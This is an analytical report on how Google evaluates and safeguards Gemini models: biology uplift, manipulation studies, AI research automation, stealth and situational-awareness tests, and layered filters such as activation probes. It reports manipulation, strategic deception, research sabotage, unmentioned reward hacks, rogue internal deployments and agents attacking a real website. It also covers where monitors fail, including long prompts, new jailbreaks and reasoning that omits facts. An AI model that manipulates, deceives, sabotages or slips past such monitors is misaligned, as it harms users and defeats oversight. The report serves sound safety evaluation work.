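*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of AI agents that designed, ran and analysed experiments with a high-powered microscope. Agents that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent at the laboratory work.

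More recently, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents could choose the next experiment, using 20 decisions from real drug discovery and genomics projects. It is separate from the similarly named LAB-Bench. Agents received the records available at the time and proposed a next step, which the researchers compared with the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only Google model in the published results, met 18.4%.

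The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. Both high and low scores therefore call for caution. An agent that passes a knowledge test may still direct a project poorly, but it may do much better with a little guidance from a trained person.

OpenAI has been moving its tests closer to laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. It warned that benchmarks built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra carried out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. Such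 simulations matter because a novice's lack of manual skill would be less of a barrier if automated equipment could do the work. However, they leave out many of the faults and surprises of a physical laboratory.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the biological CCL. In staged red teaming, experts found that the model gave measurably more help than the web in two scenarios. Less than a year earlier, the same type of exercise had found minimal uplift from Gemini 3 Pro. This change is more informative than another high benchmark score because the exercise directly measures what the model adds to public information. But it measures help with planning and problem-solving, so it does not show whether a person could turn that help into successful laboratory work.

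Google concluded "with reasonable confidence" that Argon had not reached the TCLs for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which also places it below the CCL for those weapons. Google did not give a probability for "reasonable confidence".

The split between biology and the other domains is plausible. A nuclear weapon requires material that is extremely hard to obtain, even with better advice. Biological work depends more on choosing methods and correcting mistakes, and a capable model can help with both. Separate verdicts are therefore more useful than the single CBRN verdict Google gave for Gemini 3 Pro, because they show which kind of help has improved.

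Google DeepMind's Argon report also has separate sections on outside CBRN testing and on "additional static evaluations", which are tests with fixed questions. The word "additional" suggests that these tests are now supporting evidence for the verdict rather than its main basis. That would be a sensible change, because many of these benchmarks are already too easy for current models.

### What a 2025 trial says about a 2026 model

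The laboratory trial began about 15 months before Google launched Argon. Its results are a useful baseline for the models of mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5, and show how hard the work was for novices. They are much less useful for estimating how often a newer model would give bad advice, which was one reason participants failed.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the trial's transcripts. The newer models also handled badly written questions better, which matters because novices write many of them. The team expects that future trials with more advanced models could show greater uplift. With better advice, practical skill could become the only remaining obstacle for more people.

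Participants would probably be different now too, because people have more experience with AI models. Hong and colleagues expected this experience to affect how much help novices could get from the models. They warned against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models, or the effect of systems with additional tools. The trial is therefore not good evidence that Argon is below the biological CCL. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with Gemini 3 or Gemini 4, so it would also be wrong to assume that Argon has overcome the problems that earlier models could not.

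Trials are slow in other fields too. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of language models in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier. The Active Site trial was faster. It used current models, and its results were published within six months of the last session. But almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time were scheduled for its participants, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling in the completion rate would need more than four times as many people, so Google could not run one for every new model.

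A cheaper approach would be to give new models the questions that novices asked in 2025 and have experts check the advice. Researchers could then run smaller physical trials on the stages where the advice had improved most. Measuring progress through each stage, as Hong and colleagues did, would also give more information than counting only the few people who finish. Google said in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it was investing in laboratory trials of its own. Argon would be a good model to test in one, because the experts have already found two scenarios where it does better than the web.

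## Testing for manipulation, AI research ability and evasion of oversight

Google can try to keep a small number of dangerous users from getting help with hacking or weapons. Restricting access works less well for manipulation, because charities, advertisers and political campaigners have honest reasons to ask for persuasive writing. It works even less well for AI research and evasion of oversight, because the people using the model may be Google's own staff. Google still tests for all three abilities, but much of the evidence comes from how people react to a model and from what happens inside the company.

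### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Google uses El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs when manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, and outcome harm occurs when the resulting decision does damage. If a chatbot invents a deadline to rush someone into an investment, it causes process harm even if the investment makes money. It also causes outcome harm if the person loses their savings.

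Google's framework counts only outcome harm, but its tests cover both the process and the outcome of manipulation. For its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind measured how often the model used manipulative techniques (propensity) and whether people changed their minds or behaviour (efficacy). Whether the model reaches the CCL depends mainly on efficacy, because the CCL concerns deliberate misuse. A malicious user would tell the model to manipulate people, so the main question is whether it would succeed.

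To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, Google had a second chatbot play a user with a decision to make. In the control condition, Google told Gemini only to help the user decide. In the adversarial condition, Google told it to argue for a particular position and gave it a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions. The increase in the control condition is more troubling because Google had not asked the model to persuade the user.

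### The study of 610 people

Google measured efficacy in a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot in the adversarial condition. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position, as a baseline without AI. Participants rated the strength and direction of their opinion before and after. To measure behaviour, Google recorded whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. An ethics committee run within Google DeepMind but staffed by outside academics approved the study.

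Google compared the groups using an odds ratio. If a share *p*₁ of the chatbot group signs a petition and a share *p*₀ of the flashcard group does, then:

*odds ratio* = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]

An odds ratio of 2 would raise a signing rate of 10% to about 18%, adding roughly 8,200 signatures across 100,000 conversations. If only 0.1% of people would have signed without the chatbot, the same odds ratio would add about 100. Estimating harm therefore also requires knowing how many people the model reaches and how willing they already were to act.

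On most measures, both Gemini models changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. The study found no significant difference between the two models, and the results were not close to the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to attempt manipulation than its predecessor, but showed no sign of being better at it. That suggests more process harm, which the CCL does not cover. Google said it would keep monitoring this behaviour and look for further safeguards.

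The study was too small to show modest differences between models. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, the difference has to be at least about:

2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes and *p* is the typical rate of the behaviour. If *p* is 30%, a study with groups of 421 and 189 can reliably detect a difference of at least about 11 percentage points. Two models tested on 421 people each would have to differ by about nine points for the study to reliably detect the difference. A new model could be several points more persuasive without a study of this size detecting it, and a few points matter if a campaign reaches millions of people.

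Larger studies are possible. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute presented findings from nearly 100,000 participants. Two groups of 5,000 would be enough to detect a difference of less than three points. Google DeepMind's researchers have also run a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. They found the model they tested could change beliefs and behaviour in experimental settings.

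The comparison with flashcards also doesn't show how much manipulation contributed. The chatbot group got a conversation, tailored arguments and possibly manipulation, while the flashcard group got none of these, so the study measures only their combined effect. A chatbot can change someone's mind by answering their objections honestly. A third group, talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade honestly, would help to separate the effect of honest persuasion from that of manipulation.

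### Willing to persuade, but how dangerous?

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, focusing on how malicious users might exploit it. They found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. However, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro complied, without a jailbreak, with almost any persuasion request in their test. Recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics, which included radicalisation and child sexual abuse.

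The two results may differ because the testers counted different things. A calm, well-written argument for joining an extremist group is an attempt to persuade, but a classifier that looks for overtly harmful text might miss it. Counting attempts is more relevant for judging misuse, since recruiters benefit from sounding reasonable. Gemini's compliance shows that Google's safeguards allowed requests that its competitors refused, but not how many people the resulting arguments would convince.

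The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon against the manipulation CCL takes up about 11 pages of Google DeepMind's report on the model, more than the CBRN and cyber assessments combined, although neither of the model's two "cannot rule out" verdicts concerned manipulation. The report's evaluation of misuse safeguards has sections on cyber and CBRN but none on manipulation.

### Why the manipulation threshold is exploratory

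Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) said it would keep refining its methods for testing models in this area. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind warns that both the threshold and the way it assesses the risk may change substantially.

The label is fair, because getting from a signed petition in an online study to harm on a severe scale takes many assumptions. The change of mind would have to last, hold up when people talk to friends and opponents, and lead them to do something much more consequential than sign a petition. An attacker would also have to repeat it across many people. But the experiment could also understate the danger, because participants in a paid study talk to the chatbot once and know they are taking part in research. Someone who confides in a chatbot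 every day might be easier to influence.

### Measuring AI research ability

Google expects AI that accelerates research and AI that automates it to appear together, but it has a separate CCL for each because either could increase some risks without the other. For example, a model might make human researchers much faster but still depend on them for every important decision.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each task takes a human engineer several hours. Google left out two tasks that require internet access and gave the model 32 hours for each of the other five, divided into 16 two-hour attempts.

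Google scored the tasks as if a researcher would keep the best of 16 attempts. It ran 24 attempts per task, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 from them, and took the highest score in each sample. For one task it used the average instead, because the model cannot see its own score there and so could not pick the best attempt.

With this method, a single lucky run can raise the score considerably. If one of the 24 attempts is far better than the rest, a sample of 16 has about a 49% chance of including it (1 − (23/24)¹⁶). This assumes that the samples are drawn with replacement, as is usual for this method. Giving rare successes this much weight is reasonable when a researcher can check the results and discard the failures, but the score is less informative about work where it is hard to tell a good result from a bad one.

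Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the RE-Bench tasks and about the same on the others. Its total score was still far below the alert threshold. Google reasons that RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up research as a whole.

This reasoning works in only one direction. A model could score very well on tasks of a few hours and still be poor at choosing what to study, or at noticing months later that a project has gone wrong. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. They add that benchmarks also don't show whether capabilities research speeds up more than safety research, or whether human oversight can keep pace. Google's CCLs do not measure the balance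 between capabilities and safety either. The acceleration threshold would not distinguish between AI that doubled the speed of both and AI that doubled the speed of capabilities research alone.

### Evidence from Google's own laboratories

Version 3.1 therefore lets Google also use evidence from its own efforts to speed up AI research. Few outsiders are likely to put more effort into this than Google, and its teams do all the parts of the job that a benchmark leaves out. If they use the best available model every day and progress is no faster, that is strong evidence that the model has not yet reached the acceleration threshold.

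In its Argon report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. These findings are compatible, because the parts that people still do limit the speed of the whole. If AI takes over a share *a* of the working time and does that share *s* times as fast, then:

*overall speed-up* = 1 ÷ [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

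| Share of the work AI takes over (all figures invented) | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |

Even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace of research if half the work still depended on people. The table also shows why slow progress now is a poor predictor of later progress, since each additional task AI takes over from people speeds up research more than the one before.

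This evidence is hard to interpret. Google has no identical laboratory without AI for comparison, and a faster pace could come from more staff or computing power. The word "significant" also leaves room for judgement, and outsiders cannot see most of the records they would need to check that judgement. The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, which track both the extent of automation and its effects, would give readers firmer evidence.

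FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reports that Argon's model card lists both AI research CCLs as "not reached". In October 2026, it estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google would report before the end of 2027 that a model had crossed one of its AI research alert thresholds. It also notes that on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had developed an "automated research intern", a long-standing goal. This need not contradict Google's finding, because an intern can take over many tasks without greatly speeding up the laboratory's overall progress, especially if senior researchers have to check the work.

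Experts disagree about where such automation will lead. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, possibly followed by a rapid rise in capabilities that people struggle to understand or control. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Google's two findings on Argon fit either view. Watching whether AI keeps taking over the tasks people still do, or reaches some it cannot do, would help show which is right.

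### Stealth and situational awareness

A model that does a laboratory's research could also sabotage that research. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged that the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way on its own when used inside Google, and Google's experts agreed.

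Google also tests two general abilities that a model would need to work secretly against its operators. Mary Phuong and colleagues describe the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Stealth is a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is a model's ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment, and to use that understanding to pursue a goal.

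The tests can support what the paper calls an inability safety case. If both abilities are necessary for successful scheming, a model that lacks them cannot do severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. This argument is useful because a model's goals are much harder to test than its abilities. Outside reviewers of the version Google published raised concerns that they thought limited its scope and its value for making decisions.

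| Model | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 11 on situational awareness, 1 of 4 on stealth |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 of 15 in total |

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases. But based on the model's low scores, they thought it was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness, which made severe harm very unlikely.

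Google cannot give that answer for Argon, which solves 14 of 15 challenges. The score shows that Argon has most of the abilities the tests were meant to rule out, but not that it would try to undermine anyone. Google now needs evidence about how the model tends to behave and whether its operators would catch it misbehaving. The Argon report includes a broader assessment of the risk of losing control, with a section on its key assumptions, and an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach.

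### High-risk use inside Google

These dangers can arise before Google releases a model. Google's staff may use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or prepare evidence for decisions, and a misaligned model could corrupt that work even if nobody outside the company can use the model. AI research would also speed up inside the company first.

Under version 3.1, Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk from its own staff. For the AI research CCLs and the stealth and situational awareness TCL, it must also find the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment. If the model has reached a CCL, the governance body making this decision must also have a safety case.

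The safeguards also differ. Google can limit which tools and systems the model may use, monitor its actions and pass suspicious ones to a person, audit its work, or train it further to act as intended. For a model at the TCL, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it adds protections such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

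Google can also accept a model at the TCL without further safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would create a material risk of significant harm. This is the weakest part of the rules, because good behaviour in tests is hardest to trust when a model is good at stealth. The judgement should therefore rest on more than how the model behaves when people are watching. The requirement also does not cover further development, so Google can continue training a model that it has not yet approved for internal use. This makes the distinction between developing a model and using it important.

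Monitoring the chain of thought only helps if people can read it and it reflects how the model reached its answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. It also calculated most training rewards without using the written reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to produce reassuring text. These are good signs, but a clear and informative transcript can still leave out a fact the monitor needs. Google's later experiment on reward hacks that the model doesn't mention shows how training pressure can make such omissions more common.

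Outside evidence about internal use is so far only second-hand. According to PulseAugur's *AI Labs Face Growing Risk of Rogue Agent Deployments*, a machine-written news summary, the research organisation METR ran a pilot study with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI covering February and March 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run outside the company's control, but could not yet make them highly resistant to security measures. METR expected that to change significantly in the near future and planned a similar assessment later in the year.

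## Safeguards on the model the public uses

Google places several safeguards between the public and a model's dangerous abilities because none is reliable enough alone. For example, a request to Gemini for code that exploits a known flaw in a company's email server could come from the company's security team, checking whether its systems are vulnerable, or from a criminal. Each safeguard uses different information to assess the request.

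| Safeguard | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation so far | A full answer, a partial answer or a refusal |
| Input screening | The text of the request and its context | A verdict on whether the request is dangerous |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers as it processes the text | A risk score, at very little extra cost |
| Output monitoring | The answer and the model's reasoning as they appear | A decision to continue or stop |
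| Account enforcement | A user's activity over time | A warning, a restriction or a ban |

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October 2026 with three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google analyses each request in the context of the conversation, uses internal components to catch dangerous inputs that look harmless, and monitors the model's reasoning so it can stop a conversation that becomes dangerous. Companies that build products on Gemini can set their own thresholds for common types of harm, but Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists other filters that they cannot change.

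### Teaching the model to refuse

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They typically show it harmful requests paired with refusals, and similar but legitimate requests paired with helpful answers. They then let it respond to many more requests and reward the responses that follow their policy. A well-trained model can refuse to write code that exploits a software flaw and still explain how to fix the flaw. In Google's internal tests, Argon refused requests to write exploit code or help make biological weapons.

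This training changes when the model uses an ability but does not remove the ability. The model may still answer a dangerous request that differs enough from the training examples, and it cannot check who is asking. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training techniques are not robust enough to be a sufficient defence. Their team at Google DeepMind therefore worked on monitoring, which can catch a dangerous request even when the model would have answered it.

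### Why Google does not delete the knowledge instead

A jailbreak can't extract dangerous knowledge that a model doesn't have. Developers have therefore tried filtering dangerous documents out of the training data. They have also tried unlearning, which means erasing a particular ability from a model that has already learned it, for example by training the model further on material meant to overwrite the old knowledge.

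The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains why developers still rely more on other safeguards. Much of the knowledge they could filter out has good uses. For example, the pathogen research that could help an attacker also helps a model assist with vaccine development. Removing all such knowledge would make the model far less useful to scientists, doctors and security staff. A model may also reconstruct what developers filtered out by combining harmless facts from different fields.

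Unlearning is more selective but may not last. A small amount of further training can restore the ability, and the model may infer the missing knowledge from related facts it retains. Unlearning is also hard to verify, because a wrong answer does not show whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

Developers could instead train specialised models, such as one excellent at medical diagnosis but with little knowledge of weapons. They would then have to build and maintain many models, and it is unclear whether users could rebuild the missing abilities. Filtering still makes sense for material with few legitimate uses, but it does not solve the problem of the email server, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

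### Screening requests and reading activations

An input classifier checks whether a request breaks the rules. It can be a small model trained for this task or a general model with written instructions to look for certain dangers. A separate classifier can catch requests that the main model should refuse but would answer. However, it works only from the text and may interpret it less accurately than the main model. A more capable classifier makes fewer such mistakes but costs more to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a model about as capable as the main one could double the cost of running the service.

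Probes avoid most of this cost by using calculations that the main model has already done. When Gemini processes a request, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany dangerous requests. In the simplest design, it gives each token a score and averages the scores:

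*request score* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n*

If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or send it for a closer check.

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens works badly on long inputs. Suppose harmful tokens score 10, harmless ones score −1, and the threshold is 0. A request with 20 harmful tokens and 80 harmless ones averages 1.2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear among 900,000 harmless ones, the average is almost −1, and the probe doesn't flag the request. In Google's tests, a simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

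The team's preferred probe averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. A few harmful tokens then produce a high score no matter how long the prompt is. But a long harmless prompt contains many windows, and one may score highly by accident. Some designs that relied on the highest score alone wrongly flagged a large share of long, harmless coding requests. The preferred probe also weights the tokens within each window, which helped it handle long prompts without training on them. Training an alternative design directly on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

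The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model, used as a classifier. Both were used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Test | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
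| Harmless security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks in conversations | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by an AI model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe came close to Flash overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed twice as many of the new jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also suspect that some test examples are mislabelled, which would make both classifiers look worse than they are.

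A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more legitimate requests. One of the other probes missed only 0.8% of known jailbreaks, but it wrongly flagged 44% of the very long coding requests. If Google used such a probe to block requests, the service would become useless to many programmers.

The findings helped Google deploy probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The published error rates come from research on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they indicate the method's strengths and weaknesses but do not measure Argon.

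### A billion requests, 100 of them dangerous

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose Gemini receives a billion requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A cheap filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore catches 95 and misses five, but it also flags about a million harmless requests. The chance that a flagged request is dangerous is:

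95 ÷ (95 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0095%

If Google blocked everything the filter flagged, it would refuse a million harmless requests to stop 95 dangerous ones, or about 10,500 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

Suppose a stronger filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. It costs one cent per request, while the cheap filter costs a ten-thousandth of a cent. Google could run the stronger filter on every request, or only on those the cheap filter flags.

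| Set-up (all figures invented) | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter alone | 95 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Strong filter alone | 99 | 100,000 | $10 million |
| Cheap filter, then strong filter | 94 | 100 to 100,000 | $11,000 |
| More sensitive cheap filter, then strong filter | 98 | 1,000 to 100,000 | $101,000 |

The combination costs about a thousandth as much to run as the strong filter alone and catches almost as many dangerous requests. In the last row, the cheap filter is set to catch 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flag 1% of the others. At this setting, it catches most of the attacks it would otherwise have missed. The cheap filter is set this way because the strong filter can correct its false alarms but never checks the requests it lets through.

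The two filters together block more harmless requests if they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the strong filter clears all but 100 of the million false alarms. If every harmless request that the strong filter wrongly flags is also wrongly flagged by the cheap one, 100,000 remain blocked. The higher figure is probably closer to reality, because both filters tend to misjudge harmless requests that resemble attacks. In Google's tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14.1% of harmless security questions.

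Google's two-stage system lets requests with low probe scores through, flags those with very high scores, and sends only those in between to a larger model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One combination did better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These error rates had wide uncertainty, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

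### Stopping an answer partway through

Some requests look harmless until the model starts to answer. An output monitor reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. The monitor has more information than an input filter, but it may act only after the user has seen something useful. When the model works as an agent, the monitor also has to stop dangerous commands before the computer runs them.

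Google's published probe research covers only inputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads both the request and the answer. The researchers' company, Reflection AI, built it for its model Beam. The probe updates its score at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation, so the score can rise at a harmful request, fall when the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help.

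The team taught the probe where harm occurs by dividing long records of agents' work into passages and having a language model label each one. Earlier research often gave a whole conversation one label, which makes it hard to tell whether a probe can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional processor reduced the system's output speed by 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users.

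The team also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had made on Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This is promising, but an attack counted as blocked even if the probe flagged it only at the end of the answer. Attackers also can't adapt to the new defence in a replay. The 5% false-alarm limit would be far too high for blocking ordinary traffic, though it was set using difficult records, and the probe would do better on everyday requests.

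Argon's monitor also reads the model's reasoning, which may reveal a dangerous plan before the answer does, but models sometimes leave such things out of their reasoning, as Google's reward-hacking experiment showed. Agents also create risks that no user asked for. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, Argon agents in an outside experiment attacked a real organisation's website while the API's safeguards were on.

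### Acting against accounts

Google also looks for patterns in an account's activity over time. This helps when each request seems innocent, and it keeps Google from judging a user on a single false alarm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. A user who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag, but only an 8% chance of three or more. If the filter catches 95% of dangerous requests, someone who sends ten will almost certainly be flagged at least three times.

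The calculation assumes that errors are random. A security researcher may ask similar questions every day and trigger the same false alarm each time, so Google also needs people to review the evidence before it closes an account. A ban may also come after the user has the answer. The Next Web reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI had made the model more capable. OpenAI banned the accounts, but experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate.

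In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini to research targets, correct code, and write and translate text. The group saw gains in productivity but no new attack abilities, and the hackers' attempts to use public jailbreaks failed.

Most of these tasks are ordinary enough that a filter would not flag them. Google's analysts can connect the tasks to an attack because they also track hacking groups through other evidence, such as the computers and accounts the groups use. Account monitoring is therefore more useful against known groups than against a new attacker whom nobody is tracking.

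In November 2025, the same group described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code to avoid detection. Google disabled the resources behind it and said the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device. The group also described a hacker linked to China who got help that Gemini had at first refused. Google used that case to improve its safeguards.

These reports show that Google can detect some serious misuse and learn from it, but they cannot show how much Google misses, because analysts can describe only the cases they find. The reports also cover models much weaker than Argon. Hackers who gained little from Gemini in 2025 might gain far more from a model that can complete whole attacks, so a similar number of missed cases could now do more damage.

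### Testing coverage and robustness

Google has to test its safeguards separately from the model's abilities. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards, because most report only one. The first shows how dangerous the model could be without safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) divides work on safeguards into coverage and robustness. Coverage is whether safeguards trigger on the right requests. To measure it, testers need dangerous requests from each part of the threat model and harmless requests that resemble them. The harmless requests are needed because a safeguard that blocked every question about viruses would catch all the dangerous ones but also block the harmless ones. Google assesses coverage for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.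 According to Punto Informatico, Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier models, but this is good evidence of better protection only if the extra refusals are mainly of dangerous prompts.

Robustness is how well the safeguards limit what a determined attacker can extract. Google assesses the severity of successful jailbreaks as well as their number, because some yield only vague or incorrect information and others yield detailed help with a difficult step. Android Authority, for example, reported that the security firm Aim Intelligence got Gemini 3 Pro to produce instructions for making a nerve agent and explosives. The model should have refused, but the danger depends on whether the instructions were correct and complete and went beyond what people could already find.

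Google reports that external testers who tried to jailbreak Argon on biology unlocked fewer than 1% of the sub-tasks. Dividing a harmful project into sub-tasks is a sensible way to test safeguards, since an attacker might need help with many different steps. The result suggests that Argon's safeguards block most of the biological help that led Google to say it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

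The risk this percentage represents depends on what the attacker can already do. If a project has 200 sub-tasks and testers unlock one, or 0.5%, that one answer could be enough for an attacker who can already do the other 199, but it would change little for one who needs help with 50. Attackers may also try much harder than the testers did. Google can respond to new jailbreaks after release, so the protection also depends on how quickly it finds and closes them.

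This result cannot be compared directly with the 42.5% of new jailbreaks that Google's probe missed. The probe was a single layer, tested on cyber requests to an older model, while the Argon test concerned biology and a newer system with several layers. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if every layer misses the same attacks, 10% get through. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing safeguards individually, to find the weak component, and together, to see how the whole system performs.

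### When safeguards refuse the wrong people

False alarms are most common for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In Google's probe study, the preferred probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding requests. At those rates, a security analyst who sent 50 requests a day would trigger about three false alarms a day, while a programmer who sent the same number would trigger about one every three days.

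When setting the threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security request. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that flagging some security requests is acceptable. This keeps the service usable for most people but gives little weight to the people who fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

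The probe flagged 11.5% of the harmless security conversations in the test, but the true rate is uncertain. The reported rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the test probably contained only 61 of them. The probe would then have flagged seven, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. A flag also may not lead to a refusal, since Google can send uncertain cases to a stronger model.

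Biologists face the same problem, although Gemini has not always been the strictest model. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) tested four AI models on 73 harmless science questions, worded as a beginner might ask them. Gemini 3 Pro did well, while Claude Opus 4.5 appeared to refuse some by mistake. Because the questions were harmless, the test did not measure how well Gemini refused dangerous ones. Argon's stricter CBRN safeguards may since have changed the balance between answering harmless questions and refusing dangerous ones.

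Google has good reason to accept more false alarms in biology than in most fields, because a successful biological attack could kill many people, while a wrongly refused researcher loses time or turns to another tool. The case for heavy blocking is weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find and test flaws before attackers do, and a refusal can leave a real system exposed for longer. A defender and a criminal can also send the same request for exploit code, and no threshold can block one without blocking the other. Google therefore also lifts some safeguards for users it has vetted.

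## Giving vetted users access first

Filters cannot tell a defender from a criminal who sends the same request, so Google also considers who is asking. It now vets certain organisations, then gives them its strongest cyber models before other customers and with fewer safeguards.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

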